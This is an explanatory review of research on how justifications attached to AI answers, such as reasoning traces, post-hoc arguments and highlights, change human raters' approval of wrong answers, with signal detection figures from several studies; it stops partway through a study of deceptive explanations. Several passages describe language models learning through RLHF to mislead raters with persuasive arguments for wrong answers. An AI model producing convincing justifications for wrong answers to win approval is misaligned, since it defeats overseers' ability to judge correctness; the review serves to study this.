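# How attached justifications affect human raters' acceptance of wrong AI answers

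## What changes when a rater sees the reasoning as well as the answer?

Companies that build language models, the AI systems that produce text, pay people to judge what the models write. Researchers usually call these people raters. Companies use some of the judgments only to measure how good a model is, and others to train the model to produce more of what raters approved.

A rater may see only an answer, such as an option, a number or a short statement, or may also see a justification, which means any text offered in support of the answer. Bad reasoning in a justification can help the rater notice that the answer is wrong. But a justification also argues for the answer, and can convince a rater who is short of time or knowledge of something false. Whether raters do better with justifications is therefore an open question, and answering it requires a careful definition of "better".

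### How a rating becomes a reward

The main technique for training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences, typically by asking which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people prefer and give any text a single score. The first model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring text more likely. The reward model replaces the human raters at this stage, and it has learned their mistakes as well as their good judgment.

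RLHF is now one part of a larger process. Lambert discusses it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks to determine whether, for example, a mathematical answer is right. Human ratings matter most for tasks that have no such check, and raters also tend to struggle to verify answers to those tasks.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish an output's actual correctness from an individual human's verdict on it, usually reached under time pressure, and from the score given by an automatic stand-in for that human, such as a reward model. Developers want correct outputs, but training optimizes the score, which imitates a human verdict that is itself only a rough guide to correctness.

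The verdict is rough because a rater with three minutes and a long passage to consult cannot verify every claim, and so relies on what is quickly apparent. Wen and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or long. A rater who does this isn't necessarily lazy. Approving an answer that looks right is sensible when you can't check it, because looking right and being right usually go together, but it becomes dangerous once a training process rewards answers for looking right.

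### What may come attached to an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked people questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. If a model answers only "no", a rater who doesn't know the counts has to guess whether the answer is right.

The model might add a justification to its answer of "no": Paris hosted the 1900 and 1924 Games and Tokyo hosted the 1964 and 2020 Games, so each city has hosted twice. These dates are all correct, but the list omits the 2024 Paris Games, which make the correct answer "yes". A rater who only vaguely remembers Olympic history may find the list convincing and approve an answer they would otherwise have doubted. But the same list may help a rater who watched the 2024 Games notice the error at once, when they might never have stopped to count if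 the model had just said "no".

That argument could be post-hoc, meaning a model wrote it to defend an answer that was already fixed. It could also be a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer, or a summary of such a trace. A rater can't reliably tell which by reading it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) produced all three for the same set of exam answers. They also tried a two-sided explanation, with reasons for and against the answer. The answers and traces came from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. A second model wrote the summaries, and a third, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc arguments. The summaries matter in practice because, as Palod and colleagues observe, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead of raw traces.

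None of these texts necessarily reflects how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) counts a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. One test is to alter a step in the trace and see whether the answer changes; if it hardly ever does, the trace is weak evidence about the computation behind the answer. DeepSeek V3's arguments could not have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), which reviews the research on traces, cautions against reading them as faithful records either, although they look more promising because they come before the answer.

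Faithfulness also differs from correctness, since a model can faithfully lay out bad reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models silently corrected errors in their own reasoning, so a mistake in the trace does not prove that the answer is wrong. A rater whose only job is to say whether an answer is right needs text that looks different when the answer is wrong, and can do without a faithful history of how the model reached it. Kim and colleagues accordingly define an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, with no assumption about why the model gave it.

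### Two approval rates

We need two numbers to see whether a justification helps raters tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Let h be the correct-answer approval rate, the share of correct answers that raters judge correct. Let f be the wrong-answer approval rate, the share of incorrect answers that raters judge correct. A perfect rater has h = 100% and f = 0%. A rater who flips a coin has 50% for both, and one who approves everything has 100% for both.

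Here are some invented numbers. Raters see 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, first bare, then with one style of justification, then with another.

| Invented case | h | f | Overall approval | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 55% | 30% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 0.65 | +0.20 |
| Style A | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Style B | 70% | 15% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 1.56 | +0.26 |

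Style A raises both h, the approval rate for correct answers, and f, the approval rate for wrong ones, by 15 points. The justification makes raters more likely to approve an answer but no better at judging whether it is correct. Style B also raises h by 15 points but halves f, so those raters have learned something from the text. Because h is the same for both styles, an experimenter who tested only correct answers could not tell them apart.

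The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. The idea is that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of how right it seems, and the rater approves whenever the impression passes some cutoff. Correct answers seem more right on average, but the two groups overlap. A rater can therefore differ from another in how far apart the groups lie, or in where the cutoff sits. The formulas, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give them, are:

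d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −(z(h) + z(f)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies left of the middle, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. Points left of the middle have negative values, and z(5%) is about −1.64.

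For the bare answers in the table, z(55%) is 0.13 and z(30%) is −0.52. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 0.65, and averaging them and flipping the sign gives a c of 0.20. d′ measures discrimination, the distance between the typical impressions of correct and incorrect answers, and it is zero for a rater who cannot tell them apart. c is negative for a rater who leans toward approval and positive for one who leans toward rejection. Style A changes c but not d′. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, an observer who says yes to 93% of real signals and 31% of the noise has a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5, which is good discrimination with a noticeable lean toward yes.

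If most answers are right and rejecting a right one has serious consequences, a rater should lean toward approval. This tendency becomes a problem when someone mistakes it for a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

d′ is unaffected by a rater's leaning only if the rater's impressions of correct and incorrect answers both follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal spread as particularly doubtful, and testing it requires graded confidence ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts. d′ is therefore best read as a guide, alongside h and f.

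### Figures that hide the difference

Many studies report simpler figures, which can be misleading. The plainest case is overall approval, which is 42.5% in the table for both bare answers and style B, although style B is far better. The same thing happened with real people when Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, half of them wrong. People approved 57.3% of the answers whether they saw the answer alone or with a two-sided explanation. With the answer alone, they approved 60.4% of the correct answers (h) and 54.2% of the wrong ones (f). With the two-sided explanation, h was 67.7% and f was 46.9%.

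Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, counts both kinds of error, but it mixes discrimination with leaning, and the mix depends on how many of the answers were correct. If 90% of the answers shown to the invented raters are correct, accuracy is 56.5% with bare answers and 68.5% with style A. The justification adds 12 points without helping raters tell right answers from wrong ones, because it makes them say yes more often and most of the answers are correct. If 90% of the answers are wrong, the same justification lowers accuracy by 12 points.

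Even when half the answers are correct and half are wrong, two conditions can produce the same accuracy but affect raters differently. In Palod and colleagues' study, accuracy was 60.4% with both the reasoning trace and the two-sided explanation. But the trace had a higher h (75.0%) and a higher f (54.0%), meaning that raters accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. The two conditions' rates give a d′ of about 0.57 for the trace and 0.54 for the two-sided explanation, with c at −0.39 and −0.19. Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided explanation with a genuine gain in discrimination, but the trace did about as well on d′. It differed mainly in making raters more inclined to accept answers. Each rate is based on roughly a hundred judgments, so small differences like the one in d′ mean little.

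Their main measure, "false trust", is easily confused with f. It is the share of approved answers that are wrong, while f is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. The invented raters with bare answers approve 55 correct and 30 wrong answers, so their false trust is 35%. If only a tenth of the answers were wrong, the same raters' false trust would drop below 6%, with h and f unchanged.

People's reports of their own trust are an even poorer guide, because a text can make people feel well informed while making them worse at rejecting errors. In the same study, participants said that the post-hoc argument, which a different model had written afterwards, helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, against 56.5% for the reasoning trace. The post-hoc argument also had the highest approval rate for wrong answers of any condition, 58.0%.

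### Where the comparison stops working

Reasoning can be hidden from raters only when the answer can stand apart from it. Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, the model picked an option in answer to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, so removing the argument still leaves an answer. In the other, the model wrote a computer program. Raters judge the program itself, so there is no separate reasoning to remove, and after RLHF people also approved more wrong programs. A proof is similar, because removing the steps leaves only the statement of a theorem, and judging whether that is true is a different task from judging whether someone has proved it.

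Much RLHF data consists of choices between two responses, and a general readiness to approve has no obvious way to affect a forced choice. If arguments make both responses equally more appealing, the effect cancels out. But arguments can still affect the choice when the wrong response has the better argument, or when only one response has an argument.

The other limit is that most experiments on AI explanations test advice-takers, people who make their own decision with an AI's suggestion in front of them. Kim and colleagues' participants, for example, had to answer the questions themselves. Researchers in this field call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. These correspond loosely to a high f and a low h, respectively.

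Advice-takers correspond only loosely to raters because they often have an opinion of their own to defend. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of AI-advised decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Treating those figures as h = 34% and f = 20% gives a c of about +0.6, a strong lean toward rejection. Palod and colleagues' participants, who had to say whether the AI's answer was right and mostly could not solve the problem themselves, leaned slightly toward approval even when they saw only the answer. The tasks differ in other ways, so the contrast is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a lean found in advice-takers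 carries over to raters.

An advice-taker who accepts a bad argument makes one bad decision. But when a rater accepts one and the verdict goes into a reward model, training makes the model produce more arguments like it, so later raters judge a model that has been trained to produce them. An f measured on a fixed set of answers misses this effect, because it measures only how often people accept arguments the model wrote before it was rewarded for the ones that persuaded raters.

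## Did explanations make people accept wrong advice from earlier AI systems?

Explanations often made people accept wrong advice, though not on every task. The effect is easy to miss because people's overall accuracy hardly changes. Most of the evidence comes from studies of classifiers, programs that sort cases into a few categories, such as positive and negative reviews or X-rays with and without pneumonia. Classifiers don't write out reasoning that a person could read, so researchers in the field of explainable AI built tools to supply a substitute. These tools typically highlight the words in a text that most influenced the classifier's output, colour the most influential regions of an image, or draw a bar beside each fact in a table to show its influence. Researchers hoped that people would notice when a classifier had relied on something irrelevant, and would overrule it.

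### An AI no more accurate than the people it advised

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier tests of this hope. In the studies they reviewed, the AI alone generally did better than people working with it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right on their own, about what guessing would give. With the AI's help they got 75%, but they would have got 87%, the AI's own score, by agreeing with it every time. When the AI is that far ahead, anything that makes people agree with it more will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell when it is likely to be wrong.

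Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

| Task | Questions | People alone, in pilot tests | AI alone | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 50 | 87% | 84% | 8 |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 50 | 85% | 84% | 8 |
| Law-school admission questions (LSAT), four options | 20 | 67% | 65% | 7 |

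Someone who always agreed with the AI would now do no better than someone who ignored it. On the reviews, participants began earning an extra cash bonus only if they scored above 90%, so those who wanted it had to work out which recommendations to reject.

The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and had about 100 people in each condition after screening. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and most also saw an explanation. A one-sided explanation highlighted the words that supported the recommended verdict, and a two-sided explanation also highlighted the words against it. An "adaptive" version was one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it wasn't. For the reviews, software chose the highlights, except in one group, where a researcher picked them by hand. No software could write sensible explanations for the LSAT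 questions, so a researcher condensed explanations from a preparation book. The book explained only the correct options, so the researcher wrote equally short arguments for the wrong ones.

Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people averaged 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with a one-sided explanation added (p = 0.24). Individual scores varied by five or six points around those averages, so with 100 people per group the true effect is probably smaller than three points in either direction. The differences on book reviews (p = 0.22) and LSAT questions (p = 0.64) could also easily be due to chance.

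Separating the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones gives a different result. A one-sided explanation tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. A beer review has only two possible verdicts, so accuracy on right recommendations equals h, and accuracy on wrong ones equals 100% minus f. Both h and f therefore rose on the beer reviews, as they do with style A in the invented example.

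Average accuracy doesn't show this because most recommendations were right. If an explanation made people 10 points less accurate on the 8 reviews with wrong recommendations, overall accuracy would fall by 1.6 points, and a 2-point gain on the other 42 reviews would offset that.

In the book review task, by contrast, one-sided explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI making obvious mistakes and started to discount its advice. One participant reported no longer following it after two wrong answers. Their account is plausible, but each review task contained only eight wrong recommendations, so even with many participants, one or two unusual reviews could account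 for much of the difference between tasks.

### Confidence scores as an alternative

This is a demanding test because the comparison group saw a confidence score, which can be useful by itself. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, given eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants guessed first and then chose between their own guess and the AI's. Half also learned how often the AI was right about similar people.

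Participants who saw the AI's confidence score relied on the AI more than the others did when its confidence was above 80%, but no more when it was lower. Those who didn't see the score relied on the AI about equally often whether it was confident or not. This interaction was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but showing the score did not make final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so someone who correctly doubted the AI often had no better answer.

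In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. A chart with no dominant bar might have warned people that the AI was unsure. But people who saw the chart did not switch to the AI's answer more often when the AI was confident, and they switched about as often as people who had neither chart nor score (p = 0.66). Accuracy didn't differ significantly either. The chart group and the two comparison groups had only nine people each, too few to rule out an effect of the charts. However, the score's effect was visible even in groups this small, which suggests that it is much larger than any effect of the charts.

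Later, larger studies of explanations have also been mostly discouraging. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) gave 274 people either advice alone or advice with highlighted features, similar examples, or both. They found no benefit from any style of explanation. People shown explanations with examples accepted wrong advice more often, even though these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

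In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), 121 people decided whether to lend money to loan applicants. The AI was wrong about 4 of the 12 applications. Some participants saw how much money the AI expected each choice to make or lose. They followed its recommendations more than people who saw no explanation, especially when the recommendations were wrong. The predicted profit came from the same model as the recommendation, so participants couldn't use it as an independent check. If the model overestimated a borrower, it would both recommend the loan and predict a profit on it. Jakubik and colleagues call the study a pilot and its findings preliminary.

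In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% accurate after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose over the course of the task. The study had only about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an older experiment with about 300 participants, found no evidence that explanations raised confidence more than the AI's prediction alone did, so the rise in confidence may depend on the task.

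Casolin and colleagues describe some exceptions. In one experiment, highlighted features made people more willing to adopt correct advice, with no significant change in how well they resisted wrong advice. In another, on classifying images, examples helped people specifically to identify wrong advice. Explanations can therefore be useful, but the experiments give no simple rule for choosing a useful style.

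### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no special training. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians instead, in a 2023 JAMA study. The Hospitalist reports that they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

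The explanations were heat maps laid over the patients' chest X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were about 73% accurate without help. A reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The university's account gives no confidence intervals, and a gap of 1.5 points between two groups of about 230 people may well be due to chance.

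The researchers had also built deliberately biased models. One of them gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps revealed this bias by highlighting signs of age such as low bone density, often well outside the lungs. Explanations of this kind are unlikely ever to offer a better chance to catch an error, since the reason for it was clearly visible and the viewers were professionals.

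Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help them recover. Jabbour's interpretation is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not why. A doctor who sees colour over the spine may conclude that the model is wrong, or may assume that it has detected something there that people miss.

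The clinician study provides different evidence from the beer reviews. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice on some tasks, whereas the biased models badly misled clinicians with or without explanations. Both results should worry anyone who expects reasoning to expose errors, but only Bansal and colleagues' result gives reason to think that people would have been better off without explanations.

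Two other medical studies are inconclusive about the effect of explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports on clinicians who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without, and when it was right, their confidence rose more with explanations. Good explanations should have both effects, but the standard errors were large and the study would need more participants to confirm the pattern.

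### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to estimate an average effect. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

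People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations.

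This is good evidence that explanations don't reliably improve performance, but weak evidence about whether they make people accept wrong advice. The analysis used overall measures such as accuracy, in which a higher f and a higher h can cancel out, as they did in the beer reviews. The experiments it compared also differed in many ways besides whether they included explanations. The researchers suspect that explanations work differently with different kinds of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

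The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI team with the better of its two partners working alone, and they estimate that 97.7% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The average is therefore a poor guide to the result of any one experiment.

Relative skill explained some of that variation. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One research team in the collection had used the same setup for several tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People who spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own reached 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On bird photographs, people went from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a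 task are also better at telling when to trust advice about it. That fits what Bansal and colleagues say about the book reviews, where people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

More recent experiments have not reversed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find new studies and add them to a running meta-analysis, estimates that teams perform 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone (0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps considerably with the earlier one, so the new estimate is not evidence that teams are getting worse.

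Other meta-analyses look at explanations directly. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, covered 44 studies, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes came from only nine papers. They found explanations more effective for text than for tables of data, which is mildly encouraging for raters, who mostly read text. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes the earlier findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting improvements and others negligible or harmful effects. Haag pooled data from 4,589 participants and compared people who had explained AI advice with people who had no AI at all. That comparison helps in deciding whether to deploy a system, but it cannot isolate the explanation's effect, because the people who received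 explanations also received the advice, and having AI help at all makes a considerable difference, judging by Vaccaro and colleagues' figure of 0.64.

### Why people might accept advice because it has an explanation

One theory is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. As Jakubik and colleagues summarise it, people form a general opinion of how good the AI is, explanations improve that opinion, and people then stop checking individual recommendations. If this is right, the content of an explanation should hardly matter. Jakubik and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which people followed recommendations significantly more often when these came with explanations, even ones with random content. Bansal and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in accuracy between highlights chosen by software and highlights chosen by a person, although participants tended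 to rate the person's highlights as more useful.

Random content doesn't settle the matter, because people who barely read an explanation won't notice that it is nonsense. The second theory, that people put in too little effort, has some support from Bansal and colleagues' study, in which participants described how they had used the AI. Of the comments the researchers analysed, 29 mentioned using the highlights to read faster, and 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. On the LSAT questions, where checking an argument takes real thought, only 2% of participants mentioned doing so. These are self-reports, and someone may check an argument without mentioning it.

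An experimenter can separate the two theories by changing how much effort checking takes or how well it is rewarded. Overreliance should fall when checking is easier or better rewarded if it comes from a lack of effort, but not if people have a fixed tendency to trust anything with an explanation. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues that support the lack-of-effort theory. People overrelied less when explanations were easier to use, which suggests that they weigh the effort of verifying an answer. But lack of effort probably doesn't fully explain overreliance, because Bansal and colleagues paid for every correct answer and still found that explanations increased errors.

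The third theory, information overload, is that the extra material leaves people less attention for the case itself. Jakubik and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes than people who saw only its output, and they think overload was probably the reason. But seeing how a model works also makes it look more competent, so the result fits the first theory too. The two-sided highlights in Bansal and colleagues' study are more informative, because they gave people more to look at than one-sided highlights did, yet people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. Neither overload nor a simple preference for explained advice would predict that. People evidently took in some of the content, though it didn't make them significantly more accurate overall.

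The clinicians raise another possibility, that people read an explanation carefully and still don't know what to conclude from it. Neither more effort nor a shorter explanation would help them much. Separating these causes would take an experiment that varied the explanation's content and length and the reward for a correct answer, while keeping the advice the same.

### From highlighted words to arguments

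None of these causes is specific to classifiers, but most of the explanations in these studies were very different from the text that a language model attaches to an answer. A highlight or heat map only marks something the person can already see. A written argument makes claims about the world, so it can contain an invented date or omit an inconvenient fact. It can also explain why the evidence supports the answer, which the clinicians had to work out for themselves.

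Such an argument, like the list of Olympic Games, could mislead some readers and alert others to the error, so we can't infer from these experiments how large its effect would be, or even whether it would make people more or less likely to accept a wrong answer.

The LSAT questions come closest to the rater's situation. A researcher wrote a post-hoc argument for each wrong option, and people did worse when they saw one supporting a wrong recommendation. But the arguments were only a sentence or two long, and the researcher had not been trained on what readers approved.

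The comparison groups also differ from a rater who sees only an answer. In Bansal and colleagues' study, everyone who received AI advice also saw a confidence score, which gave them a warning about some of the errors before they read any explanation. They also found out after every question whether they had been right, which raters usually don't, and so could learn to distrust the AI.

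## Do justifications written by language models raise approval of wrong answers?

Justifications written by language models usually raise approval of wrong answers, but they also raise approval of correct ones, in one experiment by much more. Results are less consistent on whether reading a justification helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Several experiments can't show whether it does, because none of their participants saw the AI's answer on its own. A developer needs that comparison before hiding reasoning from raters.

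### Questions that most people get wrong

Kim and colleagues made that comparison with 308 online participants, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Theta answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. Half of its responses included an explanation and half included links to sources, with each participant seeing every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once. Participants did not find out afterwards whether Theta's answers were correct.

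The researchers generated post-hoc explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and telling it to keep each reply under 180 words. For the bare version, they deleted the argument and kept the answer. In the table, h is the share of right answers that participants agreed with, and f is the share of wrong answers they agreed with. These rates determine d′, which measures how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, and c, which measures their leaning and is negative when they leaned toward approval.

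| Theta's response | h | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they took odd facts from two children's books and kept the 12 questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Each question had only two possible answers, so most of the pilot group found the wrong one more plausible.

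Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points (p = 0.002) and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. The rise for wrong answers is too small to be reliable by itself, because its standard error is about three points, with 308 judgments behind each rate. With sources, the explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points and with right answers by 6.5 points.

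Across responses with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by about 7 points and with right answers by about 9. They barely changed d′ (from −0.09 to −0.03) but lowered c from −0.58 to −0.82. The explanations therefore did little except make people more inclined to agree, much like style A in the invented example.

Participants' ratings fit this reading. On a 7-point scale for quality of justification, they rated explanations for right answers 5.52 on average and explanations for wrong answers 5.51. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation added only about ten seconds to the time people spent on the question, hardly enough to read a paragraph and check it. The share of people who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

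Sources without an explanation did better, lowering agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raising agreement with right ones by 6. Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link, but when Theta was wrong, those who opened one ended up with the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and invented references would presumably not have helped.

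Some of ChatGPT's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (p = 0.002). They agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation 73.2% of the time. Explanations therefore clearly raised approval of wrong answers only when they didn't contradict themselves. But the contradictions occurred in the explanations for only three questions, and people may have found those three answers easier to reject anyway.

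The experiment may also understate how often raters would approve bare answers if they saw no other kind. In their comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Everyone saw both kinds of response, so a bare answer may have looked suspicious only because other answers came with reasons.

### Exam problems that raters cannot solve

Palod and colleagues avoided this contrast by giving each participant only one kind of response. Their task was also closer to a rater's, since participants had to say whether the AI's answer was correct. Each condition had about 25 people. Each person judged the AI's answers to eight problems, four of which it got wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct verdict. "False trust" is again the share of approved answers that were wrong.

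| What raters saw | h | f | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Post-hoc argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

People distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better with every kind of justification than with the answer alone, and best with the trace. This conflicts with the abstract, where Palod and colleagues call traces and post-hoc arguments "persuasive but not informative". The trace raised acceptance of correct answers (h) by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones (f), whereas a text that persuaded people regardless of correctness would have raised both. With the two-sided explanation and, by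 smaller margins, with the summary, people accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the bare answer, though Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanation as the only condition in which they did both.

The false trust figures support the same conclusion. Palod and colleagues write that traces and post-hoc arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the answer alone has the highest figure, 47.3%. When half the answers are wrong, false trust equals f divided by h + f, so a higher h lowers it even when f stays the same, as it did with the trace. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure for bare answers to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. This explanation is plausible, and it is also a reason not to show bare answers to raters who know little about the subject.

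The same rates give a rough idea of the training signal. A correct answer was only 6 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one when raters saw the answer alone, compared with 21 points when they also saw a trace. A developer would prefer the larger gap, at least before training can make the traces more persuasive.

Each rate comes from only about 100 judgments and has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points. No value of f differs from the value for bare answers by much more than 7 points. The trace and the post-hoc argument raised h by about two standard errors, which makes the higher approval of correct answers the best-supported result in the table. The trace's advantage in d′ is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.25. These standard errors are probably too small, because each participant contributed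 several judgments.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants, before they saw the AI's answer, whether they knew how to solve each problem. People who said they knew the answer judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with bare answers and 63.6% of the time with traces. They had already written down their own answer, so they could compare it with the AI's. Accuracy was 46.7% with bare answers and 58.9% with traces for people who said they couldn't solve the problem, and 47.4% and 61.7% for people who thought they might solve it with more time. With bare answers, both of these groups did no better than guessing.

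This breakdown is weak evidence that knowledgeable raters can do without the reasoning while others need it, though the idea is plausible. Few participants claimed to know an answer, and the accuracy figures for that group include 61.5% and 76.9%, which could come from as few as 13 judgments each.

People approved 86.7% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 35.6% when they said it hadn't. But they rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

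### The same verdict with and without a reason

A much larger experiment found that adding reasons made false verdicts more convincing. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, asked 1,192 people to rate how true 20 statements were, from 1 to 5. The statements were either news headlines or trivia. After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict of true or false and could revise their rating. About half the people saw only the verdict, and the others saw it with a reason. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

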